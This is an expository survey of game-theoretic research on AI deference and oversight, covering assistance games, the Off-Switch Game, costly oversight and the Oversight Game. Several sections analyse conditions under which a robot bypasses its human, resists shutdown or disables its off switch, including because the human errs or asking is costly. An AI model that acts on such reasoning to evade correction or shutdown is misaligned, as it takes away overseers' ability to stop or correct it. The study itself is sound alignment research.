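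A player's policy gives an action for every history of observations and actions she might have. It is a best response if she cannot raise the expected reward by changing it while the other player's policy stays the same. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other. An optimal pair gives the highest expected reward of any pair.

With a shared reward, every optimal pair of strategies is an equilibrium, because neither player can raise the reward by changing strategy alone. But an equilibrium need not be optimal. The x + y example, like the manager's advice, has an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information. The loss in that equilibrium is 1/12, whereas a one-bit message could reduce it to 1/48.

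There may also be several optimal pairs. The principal can use "1" to mean that x is above 1/2 and "0" to mean that it is below, or the other way round. Both codes are equally good, but if she uses one and the agent assumes the other, the agent picks y + 1/4 when it should pick y + 3/4, and vice versa. The expected loss is then 13/48, or about 0.27, more than three times the loss with no message. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe an optimal pair as the best that the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. They leave to later work the question of how two independent players would arrive at such a pair.

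### Why optimal pairs are hard to find

Computer scientists use the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, as the standard model of several decision-makers who pursue one reward on the basis of different observations. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the actions. A partially observable assistance game is equivalent to a Dec-POMDP with two players. Treating θ as a part of the state that only the human observes turns the game into a Dec-POMDP, and giving θ just one possible value turns a two-player Dec-POMDP into a game. Anything that makes one problem hard to solve therefore makes the other hard too.

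Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, established how hard, in a result that dates from 2000. They considered problems with a fixed number of steps, smaller than the number of states, and compared three cases:

| Who decides | What they see | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| One player | The full state | P-complete |
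| One player | Partial observations | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more players | Separate partial observations | NEXP-complete |

Computers can solve problems in P in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. PSPACE-complete problems probably have no polynomial-time algorithm, and the exact algorithms for the one-player case take exponential time. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in exponential time. A problem is NEXP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NEXP, and NEXP-complete if it is also in NEXP. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve every NEXP-hard problem of this kind, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time.

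The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a square board can be tiled legally, given that only certain tiles may lie next to each other. Bernstein and colleagues turn this into a game in which each of two players sees one randomly chosen square and names a tile for it. They lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same legal tiling, for instance because the squares are neighbours and the tiles do not match. Since neither player knows which square the other has seen, they can be sure of avoiding a loss only if they agreed on a complete legal tiling in advance.

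A short game can require a very large plan. If each side of the board has 2²⁰ squares, chance can reveal the two positions bit by bit in only 80 steps, but the players need a plan that covers about a trillion squares. The players in this proof always receive the same reward, so the difficulty does not come from conflicting interests.

A single player with partial observations also has a vast number of possible histories, but she can summarise her history in a belief, a probability for each state, and plan from that. Two players with separate observations have separate beliefs, and each has to allow for everything the other might have seen. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump in complexity from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief state. A channel that made all observations public would reduce the problem to the one-player case.

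*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. For every class of problem it considers, adding communication leaves the worst-case complexity unchanged. The conclusions probably differ because communication makes the computation easier when players can share everything they know without penalty. If messages are limited or carry a penalty, the players also have to plan when to send one and what to put in it. The paper does identify classes of decentralised problem that are much easier than the general case, including some solvable in polynomial time.

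The original game, in which only the human has private information, is also easier to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse it by imagining a coordinator who sees only what both players see and gives each player a rule for turning private information into an action. In a general Dec-POMDP, the private information includes each player's whole history of observations, but here it is only θ. With 100 world states and 10 possible values of θ, for example, the coordinator has 1,000 hidden states to consider. There is always an optimal pair of policies in which the past affects the players' actions only through the robot's belief about θ.

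The coordinator still has to choose among many rules. If the human has 5 actions and θ has 10 possible values, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, ways to assign an action to each value. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the human is fully informed. The method finds exact solutions to larger problems, in which the human teaches and the robot interprets her actions as teaching. It requires that the robot have no private information, so it does not help with the traveller's software in general.

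These results all concern the hardest cases, and anyone can solve the hotel problem in a minute. But the results rule out a general and efficient method for finding the best way for two players to work together, even when their objectives are identical.

### When more information cannot hurt

A single decision-maker never loses by receiving free information, since she can ignore it, but players with competing interests can be worse off for receiving it. Suppose two farmers know that one of their valleys will flood this year, each with equal probability, and they plan to sign an agreement to share their harvests. If a perfect forecast arrives before they sign, the farmer in the dry valley will refuse. Before the forecast arrived, both would have preferred to sign without it.

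*Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010) compares information structures for players who share a payoff. An information structure is a rule that determines what signals the players receive in each state of the world. One structure is at least as good as another if the highest payoff the players can reach with it is at least as high. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) applies the earlier paper's theorem to games between a human and an assistant that she may switch off. Under optimal play, one structure is at least as good as another in every such game exactly when it is at least as informative.

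In the theorem, one structure is at least as informative as another if adding noise to its signals can reproduce the other's. The noise must act on each player's signal separately, but it may depend on a shared random draw, such as a public coin toss, as long as the draw is independent of the state and the original signals. Garber and colleagues call this kind of noise a coordinated garbling.

Players with the better signals can always do at least as well, because they can add the noise themselves and then behave exactly as they would have with the worse signals. The other half of the theorem is that if no such noise turns the first structure into the second, players do better with the second in some game.

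The x + y example shows why the noise has to act on each signal separately. A device that takes both players' signals and tells the agent both x and y cuts the agent's loss from 1/12 to zero, even though it adds nothing the players did not already know between them. It moves information to the player who makes the decision, which coordinated garblings cannot do.

Garber and colleagues prove that larger sets of messages cannot lower the best payoff either, because the players can leave the extra messages unused. Emmons and colleagues extend the argument to games in which the assistant's actions affect what the human sees. There is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not withhold information, though a particular action may still interfere with the human's observations.

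These guarantees assume that the players act optimally, and actual players may do worse. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores what the assistant's behaviour reveals about its information. If she doesn't consider why the assistant asked her to decide, giving her better information can lower the payoff. Giving the assistant more information still cannot lower it, as long as the assistant responds optimally to her behaviour. They support this model of the human with experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand tended to reason only one or two steps ahead.

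### Learning to work together

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how fast a human and an assistant who have not agreed on a plan can find one through experience. They play T rounds. In each round the human sees her current preference, which may change between rounds, and acts. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The human can work out what every other combination of actions would have earned, but the assistant learns only the reward for the actions they took.

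The measure of success is assistance regret. Take the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the T rounds, chosen with hindsight. Multiply it by a factor α, which is at most 1, and subtract what the players actually earned:

regret = α × (best fixed pair's total) − (actual total).

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the players earn at least a fraction α of what the best pair would have earned.

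Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for α = 1 − 1/e, about 0.63. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Their proof relies on the fact that assistance games contain a well-known hard problem called maximum coverage. Suppose the human has five signals and the assistant has 50 possible responses, each of which satisfies some of her preferences. The players have to assign one response to each signal, so they are looking for the five responses that together satisfy the most preferences. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 63 percent of the best coverage is NP-hard. The limit applies to the worst case, and many actual games may be easier.

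How fast regret grows depends on what the players have agreed beforehand. Without a shared code, regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round falls roughly as 1/T^(1/4). With a shared code for translating sequences of human actions into assistant policies, regret grows roughly as √T, and no algorithm can improve on that rate except by logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 10,000 rounds reduce the average shortfall to 0.1 without the code and to 0.01 with it. Reducing it by another factor of ten would take 10,000 times as many rounds without the code but only 100 times as many with it.

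The slower bound includes the number of human actions raised to the power 5/4 and the number of assistant actions raised to the power 3/4. With ten actions each, these factors multiply to 100, and it takes about 100 million rounds for the bound on the average shortfall to drop below 1, which is the most the players could lose in a round anyway. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues think the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary. For now, the rates are better evidence of how learning scales than of how long a real person and assistant would take to learn.

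The proof also separates the regret due to learning what to do from the regret due to coordinating. It starts with a single planner who chooses both policies. In the real game, the human runs this planner's algorithm and plays her half of the plan, while the assistant tries to adapt. The total regret is at most the planner's regret plus a coordination term and a small allowance for bad luck. The coordination term grows each time the human changes her plan, because the assistant has to discover by trial and error what her actions now mean. The human should therefore change her plan rarely, and the assistant should adapt quickly when she does. A shared code lets her announce the new plan through a short sequence of actions, which spares the assistant most of the trial and error. It is not known whether players without a code can match the faster rate.

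Players can have low assistance regret and still have a high residual loss. Suppose the human has three equally common preferences but only two signals, and the players earn 1 when the assistant identifies her preference and 0 otherwise. The best fixed pair succeeds two thirds of the time, while a decision-maker with all the information would always succeed. Players who matched the best pair would have no regret, even with α = 1, but would still earn a third less than the fully informed decision-maker.

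The guarantees also require that the sequence of preferences does not depend on what the players do. If an opponent could choose the human's preference each round after seeing the players' past behaviour, the players in this three-preference game would lose at least T/6 relative to the best fixed pair, however long they played. A real person's preferences may change in response to her assistant, but rarely in the most damaging way. A more common difficulty is that the assistant has private information of its own, such as the software's data on noisy hotels. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave that case open.

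## When an agent with shared objectives should act alone

A traveller could let her software book hotels without asking, or she could require her approval for every booking. Even if the software shares her objectives exactly, the results can differ, because whoever makes the final decision may not know something the other knows.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but limited control over it. The board may depend on the top executives, who often approve whatever the divisions propose. An agent has real authority if the principal, who has formal authority, approves whatever he proposes. She can always overrule him, but she has little reason to if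 he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same thing.

In their model, a principal and an agent look for a good project among several candidates. The principal learns every project's payoffs with probability E and the agent does with probability e; otherwise they learn nothing. Each can raise their own probability by investigating harder, at their own expense. The principal earns B from the project that is best for her and, on average, αB from the one that is best for the agent, where α is at most 1 and measures how closely his interests match hers. A party who has learned nothing never picks a project at random, because some of the projects are very bad.

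If she has formal authority, she picks her favourite project whenever she is informed, and otherwise approves his proposal if he has one. Before the cost of investigating, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If he has formal authority, he picks his own favourite whenever he is informed, and otherwise follows her suggestion. She can then expect

eαB + (1 − e)EB.

For given values of E and e, the principal gets Ee(1 − α)B more when she has formal authority than when the agent has it. Formal authority therefore matters only when both are informed, and only to the extent that their interests differ. With invented figures of B = 100, E = 0.4, e = 0.5 and α = 0.6, she gets 58 if she has formal authority and 50 if the agent has it. If α is 1 instead, she gets 70 either way.

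When interests differ, the principal may still want to give up formal authority, because an agent whom she cannot overrule investigates more. That reason disappears when both sides have the same favourite project. Each side's payoff formula is then the same whoever holds formal authority, so each investigates equally hard either way. Aghion and Tirole similarly argue that when partners all want to maximise the same profit, it makes no difference how they divide authority.

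This result depends on how the model treats information. An informed party knows everything about every project, so the principal and agent never hold different parts of the relevant information, whereas the traveller and her software do. Each party also bears the burden of its own investigation and would rather the other did the work, so they do not fully share objectives even though they agree about which project is best.

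Formal authority can also mean little in practice. Aghion and Tirole show that principals tend to investigate each proposal less when they supervise many agents, and are more likely to approve without much checking when they have to decide quickly. A user who must approve every action of a busy software agent has formal authority over all of its actions but may have real authority over very few.

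### The Off-Switch Game

Computer scientists began asking who should decide because they worried that machines would resist being shut down. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Earlier researchers had tried to modify a machine's utility function so that it would accept shutdown, but at best they could make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot that pursues whatever the human wants but is uncertain what that is.

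The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to both of them. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act without asking, and both get U.
- It can wait. The human then either lets it act, and both get U, or switches it off, and both get 0.
- It can switch itself off, and both get 0.

The first option covers every way of bypassing the human, including disabling the off switch. The second option is deference, in which the agent waits for the principal's decision. The game therefore applies to any agent that has to choose between acting and asking.

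A rational human lets the robot act when U is above zero and switches it off when U is below zero. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. A robot that does not wait has to choose between acting, which is worth E[U], and switching itself off, which is worth 0. The gain from waiting is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The gain from letting the human choose cannot be negative, because her choice is at least as good as either of the robot's fixed choices for every value of U. The same reasoning shows that free information never hurts a single decision-maker. If E[U] is positive, the robot would otherwise have acted, and the gain equals the average harm she prevents. If E[U] is negative, the robot would otherwise have switched itself off, and the gain equals the average benefit she allows. The gain is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

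Suppose, with invented figures, that U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If the robot acts, the expected value is 7 − 6 = 1. If it waits, the human blocks the bad cases and the expected value is 7. The gain of 6 is the expected harm she prevents, 0.3 × 20. A much more confident robot still gains a little by waiting. If the action is good with probability 0.99, acting yields 9.7 and waiting yields 9.9.

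Waiting is better than acting only because the human's decision depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would yield 0.5, less than the 1 from acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch pressed at random to a lightning strike, which gives the robot no information about whether its action was a good idea.

The human in this game knows everything that matters, so a robot that waits achieves the pooled-information benchmark. In the first example, a robot that always acted alone would leave a residual loss of 6.

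Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also calculate the gain when the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution. The gain grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks as the average moves away from zero. If the average is 1, the gain is 0.08 with a standard deviation of 1 and 1.53 with a standard deviation of 5. With the standard deviation still at 5, raising the average to 5 cuts the gain to 0.42.

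Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot may need an off switch even if it knows the human's utility function exactly, because the human may know something about the world that the robot does not. The robot may then choose a course that she knows to be disastrous, so waiting for her can be valuable.

### When the human makes mistakes

The case for waiting is weaker if the human may decide badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler has little idea when to stop it, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

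The effect is easy to see in the example where a good action is worth 10 and a bad one costs 20. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability q, whichever kind of action it is. With a 0.7 chance that the action is good, waiting yields 7 − 13q, which is more than 1 as long as q is below 6/13. The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Chance that the action is good | Payoff from acting | Payoff from waiting if the human never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
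|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 46% |
| 0.90 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 18% |
| 0.97 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 6% |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0% |

The last row matches a result that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove. If the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational, so any chance that she errs is a reason to bypass her. This is a problem if the robot's certainty is mistaken.

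People probably make fewer errors when more is at stake, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which the human lets the robot act with probability

1/(1 + exp(−U/β)).

A larger β means a less rational human. If β is 10 in the first example, she approves the good action 73 percent of the time and the bad one 12 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 4.4, which is less than 7 but still more than 1.

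When the robot's belief is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting becomes

σ² × (average slope of her approval probability) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot's best guess).

The slope measures how much more likely she is to approve as U rises. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. Waiting is best when the first term exceeds the second, which happens when the robot is uncertain enough and her decisions respond strongly enough to U. Waiting cannot be best if, on average, she becomes less likely to approve as U rises.

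Later work relaxes these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the normal distribution and the specific formula for human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics of its beliefs and of the human's irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage in which the robot learns. In its example, the human compares risottos made with different amounts of butter, from which the robot infers her taste. The robot then decides whether to make a new recipe, ask her about it or do nothing. She sometimes confuses recipes that she likes almost equally.

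Benavoli and colleagues find that a robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about its user's utility. The robot learns more about her preferences from each comparison, so if it learns successfully, it will have less and less reason to defer to her, since she makes mistakes.

Designers might give a robot a stronger incentive to wait by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulate this with a robot that receives a noisy signal of a customer's preferences. The robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Beyond a certain point, additional uncertainty makes the robot less useful because it gets worse at choosing which action to propose. The loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

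### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the human knows everything the assistant knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption in the Partially Observable Off-Switch Game, where each side may see something the other does not. The game is a partially observable assistance game with a single action to decide on. As before, the assistant acts, waits or switches itself off. If it waits, the human approves or refuses the action based on her own observation.

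In their main example, the human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains code for the job from another program and checks it. The code is either legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

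| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a computer with version 1.0, while legacy code fails harmlessly on version 2.0. Success is worth more on version 2.0 because it runs faster.

Suppose the assistant always asks. The human knows her version but not the type of code. On version 1.0, approval is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. She has version 2.0 half the time, so the average payoff is 1.

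If the assistant always decides for itself, it does so knowing the code but not the version. Running legacy code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average, so the assistant runs it. Running modern code is worth (−5 + 5)/2 = 0 on average, so it doesn't matter whether the assistant runs it. The average payoff across the two kinds of code is 1/2.

The human and the assistant do better by dividing the decisions. The assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks about modern code. When asked, the human refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The code runs in every case except the one that would crash the computer, and the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues report that this is the only optimal pair of policies.

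| Arrangement | Average payoff | Shortfall from pooled information |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant always decides | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| The assistant always asks | 1 | 1 |
| The assistant runs legacy code and asks about modern code | 7/4 | 1/4 |
| One decision-maker knows the version and the code | 2 | 0 |

Garber and colleagues give the figures of 1 and 7/4, and the other two follow from the same payoffs by arithmetic. Even with shared objectives and the best possible plan, there is a residual loss of 1/4, because legacy code runs on version 2.0 a quarter of the time, with a loss of 1.

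The assistant cannot avoid this loss by asking about legacy code too, because the human could not tell which type of code a request concerned. On version 2.0 she would have to approve both types or refuse both, and on version 1.0 she would refuse legacy code that would have worked. If the assistant could tell her the type, she could decide correctly every time and the payoff would be 2.

Asking only in some cases also gives the human information. If she knows the assistant's policy, she can infer from any request that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues describe waiting as implicit communication that can carry one bit of information.

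### When one side can make every decision

Garber and colleagues prove that if one player knows everything relevant that the other knows, that player can make every decision without any loss, even without knowing the full state of the world. If that player is the human, at least one optimal pair of policies has the assistant always wait, and if that player is the assistant, at least one has it never wait.

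The reason is that, given any optimal pair of policies, an assistant that knows what the human has observed can work out whether she would have approved, and then act or switch itself off accordingly. This gives the same result in every case without asking her. If the human knows what the assistant has observed, the assistant can wait every time, and she can do whatever the original pair would have done.

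The part of this result about the assistant resembles the earlier proposition that an agent with the principal's objectives and all of her information causes no agency costs. The part about the human covers the original Off-Switch Game. The result also applies when one side can fully report its observation, since the other side then knows everything that both of them know. Neither part applies to the traveller and her software, or to the players in the file-deletion game, unless one side can tell the other enough.

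### Why better information can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues show that an assistant should sometimes defer less when the human learns more, or when the assistant itself learns less, although the two extreme cases suggest the opposite. They explain that what the players know determines the sets of cases in which they can make the action happen. In the file-deletion game, for example, no pair of policies runs the code in exactly the two cases where it works. New information can make a better set of cases available, but acting in exactly those cases may require the assistant to ask less often.

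A second version of the file-deletion game shows how a better-informed human can have this effect. There are now three versions of the operating system and two types of code, A and B, and all six combinations are equally likely. The assistant sees the type of code. Running it is worth:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

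Suppose first that the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is 1, running the code would lose 3/4 on average, so she refuses. If it is 2, she approves. The assistant's best policy is to ask every time, which gives an average payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If she can see the full version number, she approves on version 1.1, because the possible gain of 3 outweighs the possible loss of 2, but still refuses on version 1.0. This improves her decisions about code B but makes her a poor judge of code A, since she refuses it on version 1.0, where it would gain 1, and approves it on version 1.1, where it loses 2. The assistant therefore runs code A without asking and asks only about code B. The average payoff rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the assistant had kept asking every time.

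Residual loss rises in this example even though both players are better off. When the human saw only the first digit, a payoff of 1 was the best anyone could achieve with the information available, so there was no residual loss. With the full version number, a single decision-maker who also knew the type of code could achieve (1 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 5/3. The players get 4/3, which leaves a loss of 1/3. A larger residual loss may therefore mean only that the players have more information to combine.

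An assistant can also ask less often because it knows less. In another of Garber and colleagues' examples, the assistant can try to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code, at the risk of adding new ones. The programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and each is equally likely. The code is equally likely to contain few, some or many bugs. The values of trying to fix them are:

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
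|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An assistant that can tell the three cases apart asks when there are few or some bugs and acts without asking when there are many. When asked, a novice approves the fix and an expert refuses it, so the fix happens exactly when it is worthwhile, and the average payoff is 11/6. If the assistant cannot distinguish "some" from "many", it acts without asking whenever there are more than a few bugs, because the fix is then worth (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5 on average to an expert and more to a novice. It asks only when there are few bugs, and the average payoff drops to 5/3.

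These effects do not depend on the human making clever inferences from the assistant's behaviour. Garber and colleagues find that the same policies remain best in both examples even if she ignores anything she could learn from a request.

Letting the assistant say more can have a similar effect. Garber and colleagues describe a game in which the assistant makes one of three observations, X, Y or Z, and the human is in one of four equally likely situations. X and Y each have probability p, and Z has probability 1 − 2p. With their published payoffs, acting alone after Z and always waiting are equally good policies. Raising one payoff from 1 to 1.5 in the table below breaks the tie. Each entry is the payoff multiplied by the probability of the assistant's observation, so the average payoff is the sum of the entries for the cases in which the action happens, divided by four.

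| The human's situation | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

If the assistant cannot send any information, it always waits. The human approves only in situation 4, and the average payoff is 30/4 = 7.5.

The agent can now choose between two messages when it asks. Telling the principal whether it saw X or Y is most valuable, because she can then approve in situation 1 after X and in situation 2 after Y. If the agent also asked after Z, it would have to reuse one of the messages, making that message less clear. It does better to keep the messages for X and Y and act alone after Z. Acting alone after Z is worth (−1 − 1 + 1.5 + 10)/4, which brings the total to 39.5/4, or about 9.9, compared with 9.75 if the agent always waited.

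The assistant now waits only with probability 2p, which can be arbitrarily small. With a third message, it could report every observation and go back to always waiting, for a payoff of about 10.4. Communication therefore reduces deference here only when the assistant has too few messages to report every observation.

Garber and colleagues also give an opposite example, in which the human sends the message. Without the message, the assistant waits in a fifth of cases. A single bit from her lets it distinguish situations that need her approval from those that do not. It then waits in two fifths of cases, and the payoff rises from 1 to 1.3.

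### Whether a lack of deference matters

One could object that these results are not a problem, because an optimal pair of policies gives the human the highest payoff she can get, so an assistant that acts alone under such a pair benefits her. Garber and colleagues give two replies. First, it is useful to understand when an assistant has a reason to avoid shutdown, whether or not avoiding it would be good. Second, the payoff function in the model may not represent everything the human cares about. It may be only the function that best describes what she acts to maximise, and most formal ways of writing down objectives cannot express some complicated preferences.

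The first reply is reasonable but does not show that anyone is worse off. The second is stronger but requires dropping the assumption of shared objectives. If principal and agent rank all outcomes and gambles alike, the objection is correct, and requiring the agent to ask more often than is optimal cannot raise the principal's expected payoff.

A principal who is not sure that objectives match may still want such a rule as insurance. In the first file-deletion game, requiring the assistant to ask every time lowers the payoff per job by 3/4, from 7/4 to 1. Suppose the payoffs in the table leave out a rare harm of 100, such as the loss of irreplaceable files, which the human would recognise and veto if the assistant asked. The rule is worth having if acting alone would cause that harm in more than 0.75 percent of jobs. Garber and colleagues likewise conclude that designers should weigh payoffs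 against deference in the setting where they will use the assistant.

Describing the results in terms of shutdown can make them sound more alarming than the examples are. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises them as showing that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. In the model, however, resisting shutdown and running a harmless script without asking are the same move. A real assistant might run the script and leave its off switch alone, so that the human could still stop it later, but the model can't represent this because it includes only one decision.

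### The assumptions behind the model

Garber and colleagues assume that the human is rational, that both players know the rules of the game and that they interact only once. They also study optimal policies, which real players may not find. Deciding whether any pair of policies can reach a given payoff is NP-complete in these games. This is easier than in decentralised control generally, but no efficient method is known for all cases. Garber and colleagues leave open whether situations like their examples arise often in practice.

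Repeated interaction could change the results in either direction. A human's answer to one request may teach the assistant what to do about later ones, which makes early requests more valuable and later ones less so. In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyze, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. They suggest that a robot with other sources might do best to disable its off switch, gather the information itself and then decide whether to act.

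Both games also assume that answering takes none of the human's time or attention. Garber and colleagues cite work by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showing that the main results of the original game depend on this assumption. In the first numerical example, where waiting gains 6, a request would not be worth making if the time and attention it took were worth more than 6, however rational the human was. *The Oversight Game* therefore models a human with limited capacity for oversight and examines when she should use it.

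## Costly oversight and unheeded warnings

In the Off-Switch Game, a robot can consult the human without penalty. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows how much corrigibility, a machine's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, depends on this assumption in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). If asking carries no penalty and the human never errs, even a robot that already knows the value of its action loses nothing by asking. Once asking takes up the human's time, a robot that knows its action is good will act without asking, and an uncertain robot has to weigh her time against what it would learn.

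Suppose again that an action is worth 10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and that each request takes time worth 0.5. The robot should then ask only when the chance that the action is good lies between 5 and 97.5 percent. Below that range it should switch itself off, and above it, it should act. This game had no agency cost when requests were free, but now it has one whenever the robot is uncertain. If the chance is 70 percent, asking adds a monitoring cost of 0.5, while acting without asking would leave a residual loss of 6.

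Long jobs make the problem worse. Freedman and Gleave expect people to make more mistakes when they judge a complicated plan than when they judge a single action. One remedy is for the robot to ask about small steps, but then the number of requests grows in proportion to the length of the job. If a job has 200 steps and each answer takes ten seconds, the human spends more than half an hour answering. Freedman and Gleave describe as practically useless a household robot that asks permission before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. The best robot will therefore sometimes take an action of uncertain value without asking, but it will still stop if told to.

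Small steps may not even be easier to judge. A reader of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* replied with the example of a human approving each bit that a machine sends over the internet. Each request is tiny, but the human has no idea what the bits will do.

A robot that makes repeated requests can also ignore an order to shut down if the human has too few ways to answer. In Freedman and Gleave's example, a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. It proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that this action is bad, but it stays on because it has 99 rounds left to ask about the other one. Letting the human answer "wait" solves this. She can then reject one action without ending the game, and the robot can infer from an order to shut down that it has nothing better to propose.

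### When to ask and when to oversee

*The Oversight Game*, from October 2025, extends the problem to many steps. At each step, a trained agent with fixed behaviour proposes an action. A control layer around the agent then chooses to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", while the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". She can replace the action or shut the system down only if the machine asks and she oversees. The two choose simultaneously because people cannot watch every decision as it happens.

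The players may have different rewards, but the main theorem applies only to Markov potential games. In such a game, if either player changes policy alone, that player's expected reward changes by exactly as much as a shared function called the potential. The human's expected reward is therefore the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the machine's policy. The ask-burden assumption is that this remainder does not fall when the machine switches from asking to playing in any one state. This assumption could fail if the human were a trainee who learned something from every request and the machine placed no value on her training.

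Under these conditions, if switching from asking to playing doesn't make the machine worse off, it doesn't make the human worse off either. Suppose the switch gains the machine 5. The potential rises by 5, and the human gains 5 plus the change in her remainder, which by assumption is not negative. Without that assumption, her remainder could fall by 8, and she would lose 3. When the two players share a reward, both conditions hold automatically, and the theorem amounts to little more than the fact that whatever benefits one benefits the other. The paper also covers rewards that are nearly the same. If each player's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per step, a switch that benefits the machine can lower the human's total by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

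This guarantee compares playing with asking while the human's behaviour stays the same, which limits what it can promise. Suppose the proposed action is certain to be unsafe. The penalty is 50, asking costs 0.1 and overseeing costs 0.1, as in one of the paper's experiments. Both players then receive:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Machine plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Machine asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

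If the human trusts, both she and the machine do better when the machine plays than when it asks. The theorem holds, yet both are 49.8 worse off than they could be. Neither can do better by changing only their own action, so playing and trusting is an equilibrium, as is asking and overseeing.

The paper's two further theorems require a shared reward that consists only of penalties for each unsafe action, each request and each time the human oversees. The reward leaves out the agent's original task, so designers only have to specify which actions are unsafe and how heavily to penalize requests and oversight. The first theorem, on safety, assumes that at least one pair of policies never leads to an unsafe action. Among all such pairs, the one with the lowest expected cost of oversight is stable, in the sense that neither player can reduce the cost alone without risking an unsafe action. The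 proof is almost immediate, because the shared reward of a safe pair is minus its cost of oversight.

A large enough penalty can also make every optimal pair safe, provided that every unsafe pair has a minimum probability η of a violation. The paper sets the threshold at the combined cost of asking and overseeing, divided by (1 − γ)η. Its proof counts late violations at full weight even though the reward discounts them, so the penalty may need to be larger than this.

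The other theorem limits how much performance on the original task can fall. If each correction loses at most ε of expected task value compared with letting the trained agent continue, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). This limit can be weak. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 it is 10, the entire reward for reaching the goal in the paper's first experiment. Shutting the system down meets the condition only if stopping is nearly as good for the task as continuing.

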